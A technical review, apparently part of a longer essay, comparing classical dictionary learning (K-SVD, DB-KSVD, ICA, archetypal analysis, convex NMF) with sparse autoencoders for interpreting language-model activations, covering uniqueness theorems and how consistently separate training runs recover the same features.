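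The 2006 replacement rule solves the example in one round. Both data points are equally badly represented, so either could replace the dead atom. Suppose (1, 0) is used. That point now has no error, which reduces the total error from 1 to ½. Only (0, 1) still uses the first atom, so the SVD moves the atom there and the total error falls to 0. With only one live atom, the total error could not fall below 1.

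A partial minimum is not necessarily a local minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together, as gradient descent does, might still lower the error. The theorem therefore proves that training could stall at many points, but not that it usually stalls there. It also relies on an approximation in which features nearly always occur alone, and it leaves out the encoder's biases.

The researchers also tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms for 30,000 steps, and resampling after step 5,000 lowered the final loss. They did not check whether the revived atoms were meaningful.

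The same paper credits resampling to Bricken and colleagues and describes it as a technique that lacked a principled justification. It also cites the K-SVD paper, which contains both the technique and the explanation that it helps avoid local minima. The idea is partly borrowed, although the proof is new.

### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

Engineers had been speeding up K-SVD since 2008, but only for data with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of points. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to millions of activations with thousands of dimensions. Besides the faster matching pursuit described earlier, their DB-KSVD algorithm has three main changes:

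- **Updating atoms in groups.** K-SVD updates atoms in sequence, so that each update can use the results of the previous ones. Aharon and colleagues had tried updating all of them at once, but it gave worse dictionaries and typically took over four times as many rounds. DB-KSVD updates a small random group at a time, one atom per processor thread, and shares the results before starting the next group.
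- **Computing only what the update needs.** An atom update uses only the largest singular value and its vectors, so a full SVD is wasteful. DB-KSVD finds the new atom from the matrix EEᵀ, whose size depends on the number of dimensions and not on the number of data points.
- **Working on batches of data.** Each round uses 65,536 new activations instead of the whole dataset, much as SAE training does.

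They learned 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B, with 20 active at a time, in about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 threads. Extrapolating from a smaller problem, they estimate that the original 2006 algorithm would have taken over 30 days. This comparison leaves out the faster versions that followed it.

The time per round depends strongly on how many activations use each atom. A round took 5.5 seconds with 20 active atoms and 338 seconds with 80. With 80 active atoms and a dictionary four times as large, it took only 42 seconds, because each atom then had a quarter as many activations to fit.

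Valentin and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. They used six of its metrics:

- how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions
- how well written descriptions predict when atoms are active
- how common feature absorption is
- how well a few atoms detect a known concept
- whether removing atoms removes a misleading cue from a classifier
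- how well the atoms do on RAVEL, the test of editing a single attribute

With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the basic ReLU SAE on every metric except the descriptions and one setting of the concept-detection test. It roughly matched the newer SAEs, except on the descriptions. With 16,384 atoms, it did better than almost all the SAEs on absorption. Results were similar on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model, though there were no SAE scores on RAVEL for comparison.

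The poor description scores may come from near-duplicate atoms, as Valentin and colleagues suggest. The 2006 paper has a rule for removing such duplicates, but they don't report using it. Instead, they trained the atoms in nested groups, a method borrowed from recent SAEs. This made the atoms less alike and improved the descriptions with 4,096 atoms, but not significantly with 16,384. Another possible cause is that DB-KSVD allows negative weights, and an atom is hard to describe if it means one thing when its weight is positive and another when its weight is negative.

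They also compared DB-KSVD with Top-k SAEs on a small and a larger version of the image model DINOv2. Here they computed the codes for both methods with matching pursuit, so the results depend only on the dictionaries. Each cell gives the SAE's score first and DB-KSVD's second.

| Model | Active atoms | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single atom | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
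| Small | 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.781 / 0.796 |
| Small | 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.924 / 0.861 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| Larger | 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.794 / 0.804 |
| Larger | 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.942 / 0.926 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better, but the SAE was better at giving each image category its own atom. This weakness of DB-KSVD is serious for interpretability, where the aim is to find atoms that each stand for one concept. The SAE's advantage shrank when a classifier could use several atoms.

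### How much data a dictionary needs

Valentin and colleagues take two scaling laws from the classical theory. One follows from the coherence condition. Even with the best possible dictionary, the number of active atoms for which recovery is guaranteed grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so guaranteeing recovery of twice as many active atoms takes four times as many dimensions.

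The other is a 2016 lower bound by Alexander Jung and colleagues on the amount of data needed to identify a dictionary. It grows with the square of the number of atoms and is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. The bound assumes that the active weights and the noise are Gaussian.

DB-KSVD's reconstruction error stopped falling after about 1.3 million activations, with both 4,096 and 16,384 atoms. By the second law, the larger dictionary should need sixteen times as much data. This result is compatible with the law because reconstruction error can level off while many atoms are still wrong.

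### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Counting the wrong atoms in a learned dictionary requires knowing the correct ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from known random dictionaries with 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with 10 active at a time. They also kept some combinations of concepts out of the training data. One concept appeared only with other concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with those from the second half in the test. A method that had learned to recognize this concept by the others that usually appeared with it would fail.

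They compared different ways of obtaining the dictionary and the codes. The scores below are average correlations between the true and recovered weights, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the dictionary | Method for the codes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The true dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 at every size |
| SAE training | the SAE's encoder | mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
| SAE training | FISTA | mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
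| Classical learning with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |

FISTA solves the problem when given the true dictionary, but does about as badly as the SAE's own encoder when given the SAE's dictionary. The activations therefore contain the information, and FISTA can extract it with the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's dictionary limits performance. Their measurements of the atoms support this, because many SAE atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no method for computing codes can correct.

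The conclusion doesn't hold for every SAE. With 100 concepts, the atoms of a Top-k SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. Codes computed with FISTA from these atoms scored about 0.87, even on new combinations of concepts. But only about half of the atoms that the SAE's encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was the weaker part in this case. According to the appendix, replacing the encoder improved results fairly consistently on new combinations, but not nearly enough to match the true dictionary.

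A weak encoder may also cause a bad dictionary, since an SAE trains the two together. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues started classical learning from SAE atoms, with 100 concepts, the atoms improved until they were as good as those learned from a random start. Learning from the Top-k atoms reached a score of 0.94 in 5 rounds, compared with about 50 rounds from random atoms. Better codes during training were therefore enough to correct the SAE's atoms.

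### Classical learning also fails with many concepts

With 5,000 concepts, neither approach found the right atoms. The average cosine similarity with the true atoms was about 0.25 for classical learning and between 0.2 and 0.35 overall. The Top-k SAE lost its advantage, and only 3% of the atoms it activated were correct.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that SAEs and DB-KSVD score about the same because both are close to the theoretical limit. The simulation with 5,000 concepts weakens this inference. SAEs and classical learning also scored about the same there, although far better results were possible with the true dictionary. Similar scores are therefore not evidence that either method has found the right dictionary.

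Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe scalable dictionary learning as the main open problem. In their experiment, classical dictionary learning worked well up to 500 concepts and then got worse, but this may be due more to the amount of data than to the number of concepts. They used 5,000 training examples regardless of the number of concepts. With 10 active concepts per example, each concept appears about 100 times when there are 500 concepts, but only about 10 times when there are 5,000.

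Their experiment with 100 concepts and varying amounts of data follows the same pattern. Classical learning scored about 0.5 with 100 examples, in which each concept appears about 10 times, and 0.98 with 1,000 examples, or about 100 appearances each. Repeating the test with 5,000 concepts and at least 50,000 examples would show whether a large number of concepts is a problem in itself. With 100 concepts, SAEs with ReLU and Top-k encoders scored only 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and those with JumpReLU got worse as the data increased.

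### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries from two language models, with 2,048 atoms for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B. Because the true atoms are unknown here, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification tasks to evaluate the dictionaries. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
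|---|---|---|
| Codes from classical learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |

On Gemma-2-2B, classical learning beat the Top-k SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Its lead over the raw activations was much smaller, and on Pythia-70M the difference was within the margin of error.

These results show that classical learning can run on real activations and produce useful codes. They are weaker evidence that it finds better atoms than an SAE. The classifiers could combine all the atoms, so they could work even if no single atom matched a concept. The training set for Pythia-70M was also small, at 50,000 tokens, while SAE developers normally use hundreds of millions or more. An SAE learns an encoder as well as a dictionary, so a small training set probably puts it at a disadvantage.

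### Do classical methods scale?

Bricken and colleagues set the classical algorithms aside partly because they doubted that these would scale. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern in a later survey, writing that finding a code for each input separately "does not scale to modern language models". They recommend K-SVD for small, fixed sets of activations or as a baseline.

The evidence contradicts this for dictionaries of up to 16,384 atoms. At its speed with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD would take about 17 days on one machine without a graphics card to process 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues used. The corresponding estimate for the 2021 method of Yun and colleagues was 400 days. DB-KSVD may need far fewer activations, since its reconstruction error levelled off after 1.3 million.

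Computing codes after training is not necessarily slow either. Matching pursuit starts by taking the inner product of the activation with every atom, which takes about as much arithmetic as running an SAE's encoder. If the overlaps between atoms are already stored, 20 to 80 later steps add only about 1% to 4% to the arithmetic for Gemma-2-2B. The real slowdown is larger, because the steps have to run one after another and graphics cards are built for parallel work. FISTA needs much more computation, because it typically takes 100 to 300 iterations and each one updates every weight using the overlaps between all the atoms.

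The objection is stronger for very large dictionaries. The table of overlaps has one entry for every pair of atoms, so it takes about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 atoms and 69 gigabytes for 131,072, and would take about a petabyte for the 16 million atoms of the largest SAE on GPT-4. Computing the overlaps only when needed would avoid storing the table, but each step of matching pursuit would then take about as much computation as a full pass through the encoder.

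The survey by Barez and colleagues also cites evidence that some older methods looked worse than they are. Early SAE papers found independent component analysis (ICA) less interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han (2026) found the two comparable and suggested that the earlier ICA implementations were unsuited to the size and statistics of neural network data. Shafran and colleagues found that a variant of NMF that allows negative entries in the atoms could compete with SAEs in small tests.

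Those results and DB-KSVD's suggest that researchers judged the older algorithms partly by old implementations. The algorithms remain untested on the largest dictionaries. Neither Valentin's nor Barin-Pacela's group learned a dictionary with more than 16,384 atoms, an eighth of the size of the largest that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023.

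## Whether two training runs find the same features

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so researchers can't count an SAE's wrong atoms directly. They can instead train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start and compare the two dictionaries. If the dictionaries differ, either training failed in at least one run or the activations don't have a single correct dictionary. Agreement between the final dictionaries is called stability or consistency. Mathematicians had already worked out when a single correct dictionary exists, and users of related methods had been comparing runs since at least 2003.

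### When only one dictionary fits

No dataset can determine a dictionary completely. Reordering the atoms along with their weights, or doubling an atom's length while halving its weights, leaves every reconstruction the same. At best, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale.

The codes have to be unique first. In the first section's example, the point (3, 1) had three exact codes with two active atoms, so even someone who knew the dictionary couldn't tell which was right. The spark condition rules this out. A dictionary D satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two codes with at most k active atoms each,

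Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′.

If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. The condition therefore holds when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The example dictionary, which has three atoms in two dimensions, satisfies the condition for k = 1 because no two of its atoms are parallel, but not for k = 2.

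*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that this condition on the codes also makes the dictionary unique, given enough data. For example, if three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ in three dimensions don't all lie in one plane, and two are active at a time, then every activation lies on one of three planes, one for each pair of atoms. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ in the line along d₁. Knowing the planes is therefore enough to work out the atoms.

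Suppose another dictionary of three atoms also rebuilds every activation exactly, using two atoms for each. It has only three pairs of atoms, so if four data points lie on one true plane, at least two of them must use the same pair. Two points in different directions determine a plane through the origin, so this pair spans the true plane. With four points on each true plane, 12 in total, the other dictionary must have the same three planes. The atoms lie along the lines where these planes meet, so both dictionaries have the same atoms.

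Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers any number of atoms. The dictionary that generated the data must satisfy the spark condition, but the competing dictionary can be any of the same size. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an earlier version in 2006 that also put conditions on the competing dictionary and its codes.

The spark condition is much easier to satisfy than the coherence condition. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every dictionary satisfies it if there are at least 2k dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random dictionary would satisfy it up to k = 1,152, while the coherence guarantee for 16,384 atoms ended at k = 26. But the spark condition guarantees only that the code is unique, while the coherence condition also guarantees that a fast algorithm finds it.

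### How much data the theorems need

The bounds depend on C(m, k), the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. The table gives three amounts of data that are enough to prove uniqueness.

| Atoms (m) | Active (k) | (k+1)C(m,k) | m(k−1)C(m,k) + m | kC(m,k)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 16 | 3 | 2,240 | 17,936 | 940,800 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 16,384 | 2 | 4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
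| 16,384 | 32 | about 10¹⁰¹ | about 10¹⁰⁵ | about 10²⁰⁰ |

The smallest and largest bounds come from Hillar and Sommer. The smallest uses k + 1 codes with random weights for every possible combination of atoms, and guarantees uniqueness with probability one. The largest is the size of a constructed set of codes, called a witness set, that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. The middle bound, from Garfinkle and Hillar, also uses a constructed set but needs only m different combinations of atoms.

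Any of these amounts of data is easy to generate for 16 atoms with 3 active, but none is feasible for an SAE of ordinary size. With 16,384 atoms and 32 active, even the smallest bound requires about 10¹⁰¹ activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion (about 10¹⁰).

These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and they greatly overstate how much data learning takes in practice. In the previous section, classical dictionary learning scored 0.98 on 100 concepts with 10 active after seeing 1,000 examples, while the smallest bound for that case is 1.9 × 10¹⁴. Hillar and Sommer expected such a gap because computer experiments had already succeeded with less data than their estimates required. Garfinkle and Hillar explain that much of the excess arises because the proof must cover the case where a competing dictionary spreads the data points over its combinations of atoms as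 unhelpfully as possible. In their small simulations, the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the data that the bound requires. A bound of 10¹⁰¹ therefore leaves uniqueness unproven for a real SAE but doesn't rule it out.

### Noise and the wrong number of atoms

Hillar and Sommer assumed perfect reconstruction and a dictionary of exactly the right size. Garfinkle and Hillar removed both assumptions.

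If two dictionaries both reconstruct the data to within a small error ε, their atoms differ by at most a constant times ε, after reordering and rescaling. With one active atom per activation, the atom's error is at most ε divided by its weight. For example, an atom with weight 5 in an activation reconstructed to within 0.5 can be off by at most 0.1. With more active atoms, the constant also depends on the dictionary and the codes, and there is no known efficient way to compute it in general.

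The theorem holds only for errors below a certain limit, and SAE errors are not obviously small enough. The Top-k SAEs on DINOv2 in the previous section left 13% to 25% of the variance unexplained. Two such SAEs could have quite different atoms without contradicting the theorem.

If the learned dictionary has m̄ atoms and the true one has m, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that at least

m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m)

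of the true atoms appear in it, provided m̄(r − 1) < mr. Here r is the number of combinations that each atom takes part in. In the construction behind the middle bound, r equals k. For 16 true atoms with 3 active, a dictionary of 17 atoms must contain at least 14 of them, and one of 20 at least 8. From 24 atoms on, there is no guarantee.

Other constructions have a smaller r, but r is at least 2 whenever more than one atom is active, because each atom must be the only one common to all the combinations containing it. If two concepts always occurred together, the activations could not be used to distinguish their atoms from two mixtures of them. With r = 2, the guarantee ends at twice the true number of atoms. SAE developers don't know the true number, so they can't tell whether their SAEs exceed this limit.

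### Why a unique solution may not be reached

The theorems are about dictionaries that already reconstruct the data well. They don't guarantee that training will find one. Hillar and Sommer acknowledge that they don't address whether learning algorithms converge.

In the simulation with 100 concepts, SAEs did badly even with 100 times as much data as classical learning needed, so the problem was in the training, not the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a closed-form solution for SAEs, which generally fails to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse.

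If the activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms and the data are varied enough, the theorems imply that when two SAE runs disagree, at least one has not reconstructed the activations accurately with k atoms. Agreement is harder to interpret because two runs can make the same mistake, such as mixing correlated features when k is too small.

### ICASSO and stability-driven NMF

Independent component analysis (ICA) has the same problem in practice. Its standard algorithms start from random directions and can end in different local optima. In 2003, Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen released ICASSO, a software package for finding out which components to trust. It works as follows:

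1. Run ICA many times, each time from a new random start, on a randomly resampled version of the data, or both.
2. Pool the components from all the runs and compute the absolute correlation between every pair.
3. Group similar components by hierarchical clustering.
4. Score each cluster by its average internal similarity minus its average similarity to components outside it, and keep the most central component as its representative.

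If every run finds a component, its estimates form a tight, isolated cluster with a score near 1. If the average similarity is 0.95 inside a cluster and 0.10 to the rest, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Rerunning the algorithm from new starting points tests whether it is reliable, and resampling tests whether there are enough data to support the component.

In 2016, Siqi Wu and colleagues used stability to choose the size of a dictionary. Their method, stability-driven NMF, runs NMF repeatedly for each candidate number of atoms. For every pair of runs, it finds the atom in the other dictionary that correlates best with each atom, averages these correlations in both directions, and subtracts the average from one to measure their disagreement. It then chooses the number of atoms with the lowest average disagreement. On images of gene expression in fruit fly embryos, it selected 21 patterns,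 which resembled a map of the embryo's future organs that biologists had made by experiment.

Reconstruction error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so it could not have been used to choose the dictionary's size. SAE developers have the same difficulty when they choose how many atoms to include and how many should be active.

### How to score a match

Interpretability researchers have used three main scores to compare dictionaries, and the scores can differ considerably for the same pair of dictionaries. Suppose one run finds the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another finds (1, 0) and (0, 1).

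- **Mean maximum cosine similarity.** For each atom in the first dictionary, take the cosine similarity with its closest atom in the second, and average. Both atoms are closest to (1, 0), with similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9.
- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** Pair the atoms one to one so that the total absolute similarity is as high as possible, then average. The atom (0.8, 0.6) now has to take (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.6, so the score is 0.8.
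- **Share of matched atoms.** Pair the atoms one to one and count the pairs above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, only one of the two pairs counts, so the score is 50%.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing between the atoms of two dictionaries. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, reports in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 atoms took 8 hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

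Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero on all of these similarity measures. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu compares the mean maximum similarity with its level for random dictionaries. SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer scored 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, so the random level was about 0.3. The random level is higher in fewer dimensions, because random directions are more likely to be close.

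### Paulo and Belrose: 30% of features shared

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an SAE finds a model's features or one of many possible sets. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on a layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

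They computed one matching from the decoder's atoms and another from the encoder's rows. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings paired the same two atoms and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their features. The blog post gives 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, without explaining the difference. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 30%.

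The strict definition is not the main reason these numbers are low, because most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated, and replacing one-to-one matching with the closest atom barely changed the share. As more SAEs were trained, the share of atoms with a counterpart rose only slowly. Among nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

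Many of the unmatched atoms were hard to describe, but some were as clear as any shared one. One run had an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The atom paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that are present in the activations and easy to interpret.

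Larger dictionaries and more active atoms both reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Liu's results suggest that training may need to continue long after the loss levels off for the dictionaries to settle. In the 128-dimensional transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between TopK runs kept rising for over 1,000 epochs.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to a loss function with many local optima. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it against the alternative that several dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

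### Song and colleagues: an agreement of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared seven kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 atoms, on another layer of Pythia-160M. They trained each on 500 million tokens and measured agreement between pairs of runs by MCC. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, and a variant that applies the limit on active atoms across a whole batch scored about the same.

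The two studies differ even after allowing for the fact that an average similarity of 0.80 and a share of 42% aren't comparable. In one pair of TopK runs, 83% of the matched atoms had a similarity above 0.58. Chance can't account for such high similarity, because by a rough calculation two random dictionaries of this size would have an MCC of only about 0.14.

Similar atoms also had similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both atoms in a pair and rate how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58.

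Runs agreed much more on atoms that were active more often. The average similarity was 0.51 for atoms active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the few most active ones. In artificial data where some groups of features were much more common than others, a group that occurred twice as often received about 2.5 times as many SAE atoms. This left fewer atoms for rare features, and different runs learned different rare features. This may also explain why larger dictionaries overlap less, since the extra atoms mostly go to rarer features. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which the rarest atoms were the least shared but many frequent atoms had no counterpart either.

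Song and colleagues also ran a test with a known dictionary of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active, the same problem size O'Neill and colleagues had used to measure the amortization gap. A TopK SAE with the right number of atoms and the right k reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true dictionary. An ordinary ReLU SAE peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63.

The uniqueness theorems apply to this test. There were 50,000 examples and 560 possible combinations of atoms, so each combination occurred about 89 times, and the smallest bound requires only four. The true dictionary was therefore almost certainly the only perfect solution, and the ReLU SAE did not find it. Its score is even worse than it looks because, by a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions would have an MCC of about 0.6.

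The results were worse when the SAE had the wrong number of atoms. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95) but each other less well (0.77). Two SAEs can both contain all the true features and still fill their spare atoms differently. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee stops applying at exactly this point, when there are twice as many atoms as true features. With 80 atoms for 800 features, both scores fell, to 0.75 and 0.60 respectively.

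### Is TopK more or less stable?

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agreed less across training runs than ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an ℓ1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found that they agreed more. An earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper, *Position* (2025), obscured this conflict by attributing the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, when it came from TopK SAEs.

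Each group has a theoretical reason for its result. Paulo and Belrose point out that the TopK function is discontinuous, which could create more local optima. Song and colleagues argue that TopK comes closest to meeting the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, because every code has at most k active atoms by construction. They add that the spark condition holds if an encoder E recovers every sparse code exactly, so that E(Dz) = z. If Dz = Dz′, applying E to both sides gives z = z′.

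The reasoning in O'Neill and colleagues' proof also shows that no one-layer encoder can do this exactly when there are more atoms than dimensions and two or more atoms are active. This weakens the argument only slightly, since almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition anyway. The data requirement is a bigger obstacle. For 16,384 atoms, 500 million activations would meet the smallest bound for two active atoms but not for three. The 2026 version of the paper describes its language model results as evidence of approximate agreement, not a consequence of the theorem.

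Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that both studies changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed, so a difference in what was randomized does not explain the conflict. They also report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that the SAEs may have had different numbers of dead atoms. A dead atom stays close to its random starting direction, so it matches nothing in the other run. If 20% of the atoms were dead and the rest had an average similarity of 0.9, the MCC would be about 0.75. In Song and colleagues' results, many rarely active atoms did lower the ordinary SAE's average.

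The choice of settings probably matters too. Song and colleagues tried several configurations of each type and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is a best case. Paulo and Belrose compared the types on GPT-2 without selecting for agreement. The two findings could both be right if TopK is more stable when well tuned and less stable otherwise. One could test this directly by training both types on the same layer at several sparsity levels and scoring them with and without the dead atoms.

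Neither result shows that agreement comes from learning. Two runs that start from the same dictionary can end with similar ones because neither has changed much during training. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Another group had matched features across its layers with good results, but DeepMind's researchers said that every SAE had started from the same random seed. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilization, in which runs that start from different dictionaries move toward a common one. They apply this distinction to archetypal SAEs, whose atoms are averages of data points. Song and colleagues' runs show stabilization, since they started from different dictionaries and their agreement rose during training.

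### What the stability studies took from earlier work

Song and colleagues take their main theorem from Hillar and Sommer and their metric, the MCC, from the ICA literature, and they cite both sources. But they use only part of the theory. They quote Hillar and Sommer's witness set of 940,800 codes for a problem with 16 atoms, although the same paper gives a bound 420 times smaller for random data like theirs. The 2025 version of their paper does not cite Garfinkle and Hillar, whose theorem covers the imperfect reconstructions that SAEs produce. Garfinkle and Hillar also extended the theorem to solutions that minimize the average number of active atoms, which would be a starting point for SAEs without a fixed k.

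The same version recommends using agreement between runs to choose k, but it doesn't cite ICASSO or stability-driven NMF. Wu and colleagues had already used agreement between runs to choose the number of atoms.

Paulo and Belrose cite neither the uniqueness theorems nor the earlier work on the stability of ICA. They credit their matching procedure to research on aligning separately trained neural networks. They seem to have independently rediscovered a familiar problem when they found that runs differ in the features they find, though the missing citations don't prove this. Their measurements on language models are new, as are their findings on the effects of dictionary size and training time. Within interpretability, the Conjecture report had already compared dictionaries in 2022, using mean maximum cosine similarity.

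Some later papers have made the connection. *Position* discusses the uniqueness results at length in an appendix, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Hillar and Sommer alongside Paulo and Belrose. Others, such as *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), have not. Dhor and Chen present what they believe is the first identifiability theorem for a basic object of mechanistic interpretability. Their theorem differs from the dictionary learning results because it concerns the eigenvalues of an operator that describes how activations change from layer to layer. But their review of classical identifiability results covers ICA and several other fields and omits sparse dictionary learning, which had such theorems by 2006.

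Both SAE studies varied only the starting weights, while ICASSO can also resample the data. The studies therefore don't show whether a feature would reappear with a different sample of text, and Song and colleagues say they did not test changes in the training data. ICASSO's other main idea, pooling the results of many runs, reappears in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which combines features from several SAEs into a more stable one that explains as much of the variance.

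## Features built from data points: archetypes, convex factorization and coresets

An SAE's atoms can point anywhere in activation space, so two training runs can learn very different atoms. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. This restriction turns the SAE into a convex factorization, a kind of model statisticians have used since 1994. The older work already contained evidence on whether the restriction makes the atoms more consistent across runs, as well as several ways to choose a manageable set of points to average.

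### Archetypal analysis

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman came to the idea through air pollution. Computer models of ozone formation needed about 24 hours to simulate one day, so a project could cover only a few days and had to choose them well. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, therefore looked for a few extreme cases, or archetypes, such that every real case is close to a mixture of them. If x₁, …, xₙ are the data points and d₁, …, dₘ the archetypes, then

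dⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ

xᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁d₁ + … + zᵢₘdₘ

In both lines, the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The method searches for the weights that minimize the total squared error.

The points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) give a small example. The first three are the corners of a triangle, and the fourth lies inside it. With three archetypes, the best choice is the three corners, and the code of (1, 1) is then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If we moved the archetype at (4, 0) to (3, 0), the point (4, 0) would fall outside the new triangle and have a squared error of 1.

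The mixtures of a set of points fill a region called the set's convex hull, which here is the triangle. Moving an archetype outwards enlarges this region and can't make the fit worse, so the archetypes can always sit on the boundary of the data. Cutler and Breiman warn that this makes the method sensitive to outliers. A single faulty reading at (40, 0) would pull an archetype far from the real data.

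Archetypes are easier to interpret than principal components because they are restricted to weighted averages of data points. Cutler and Breiman analyzed six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, collected to design face masks. Some of PCA's patterns had negative distances between two points on the head, whereas every archetype was a possible head. *Archetypal Analysis++* (2023) lists later applications in gene expression, climate and population genetics.

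Even with this restriction, the results depended on the starting point. Cutler and Breiman ran their algorithm from 500 random starts on each of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a local minimum instead of the best solution.

| Archetypes | Soldiers' heads | Air pollution | Fusion reactor temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 0% | 37% |
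| 4 | 51% | 30% | 73% |
| 5 | 73% | 45% | 76% |

They expected the problem to grow with the number of archetypes, and SAEs have thousands of atoms. When an archetype became redundant because it lay inside the hull of the others, they replaced it with the data point that the model fit worst. K-SVD did much the same with unused atoms 12 years later.

### Convex and semi-NMF

In *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) reached a similar model starting from k-means clustering. Ordinary NMF requires non-negative data, which rules out many kinds of activations. Their semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but lets the data and the atoms have any sign. Convex NMF also requires each atom to be a weighted average of data points.

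Convex NMF is archetypal analysis without the requirement that the weights in a code add up to one. In the example, two atoms are now enough, because (1, 1) is 0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4), and (0, 0) needs no atom. The atoms also don't have to be extreme, because only their directions matter. An atom at (1, 0) works as well as one at (4, 0), since its weight can be four times as large.

Convex NMF tends to find atoms that resemble typical data points. Ding and colleagues compared atoms from convex NMF and semi-NMF with k-means centroids on a matrix of seven points in five dimensions, after rescaling all atoms to length one. The convex NMF atoms were 0.08 from the centroids, and the semi-NMF atoms were 0.53 away. Convex NMF was somewhat less accurate, with a residual of 0.309 compared with 0.279 for semi-NMF.

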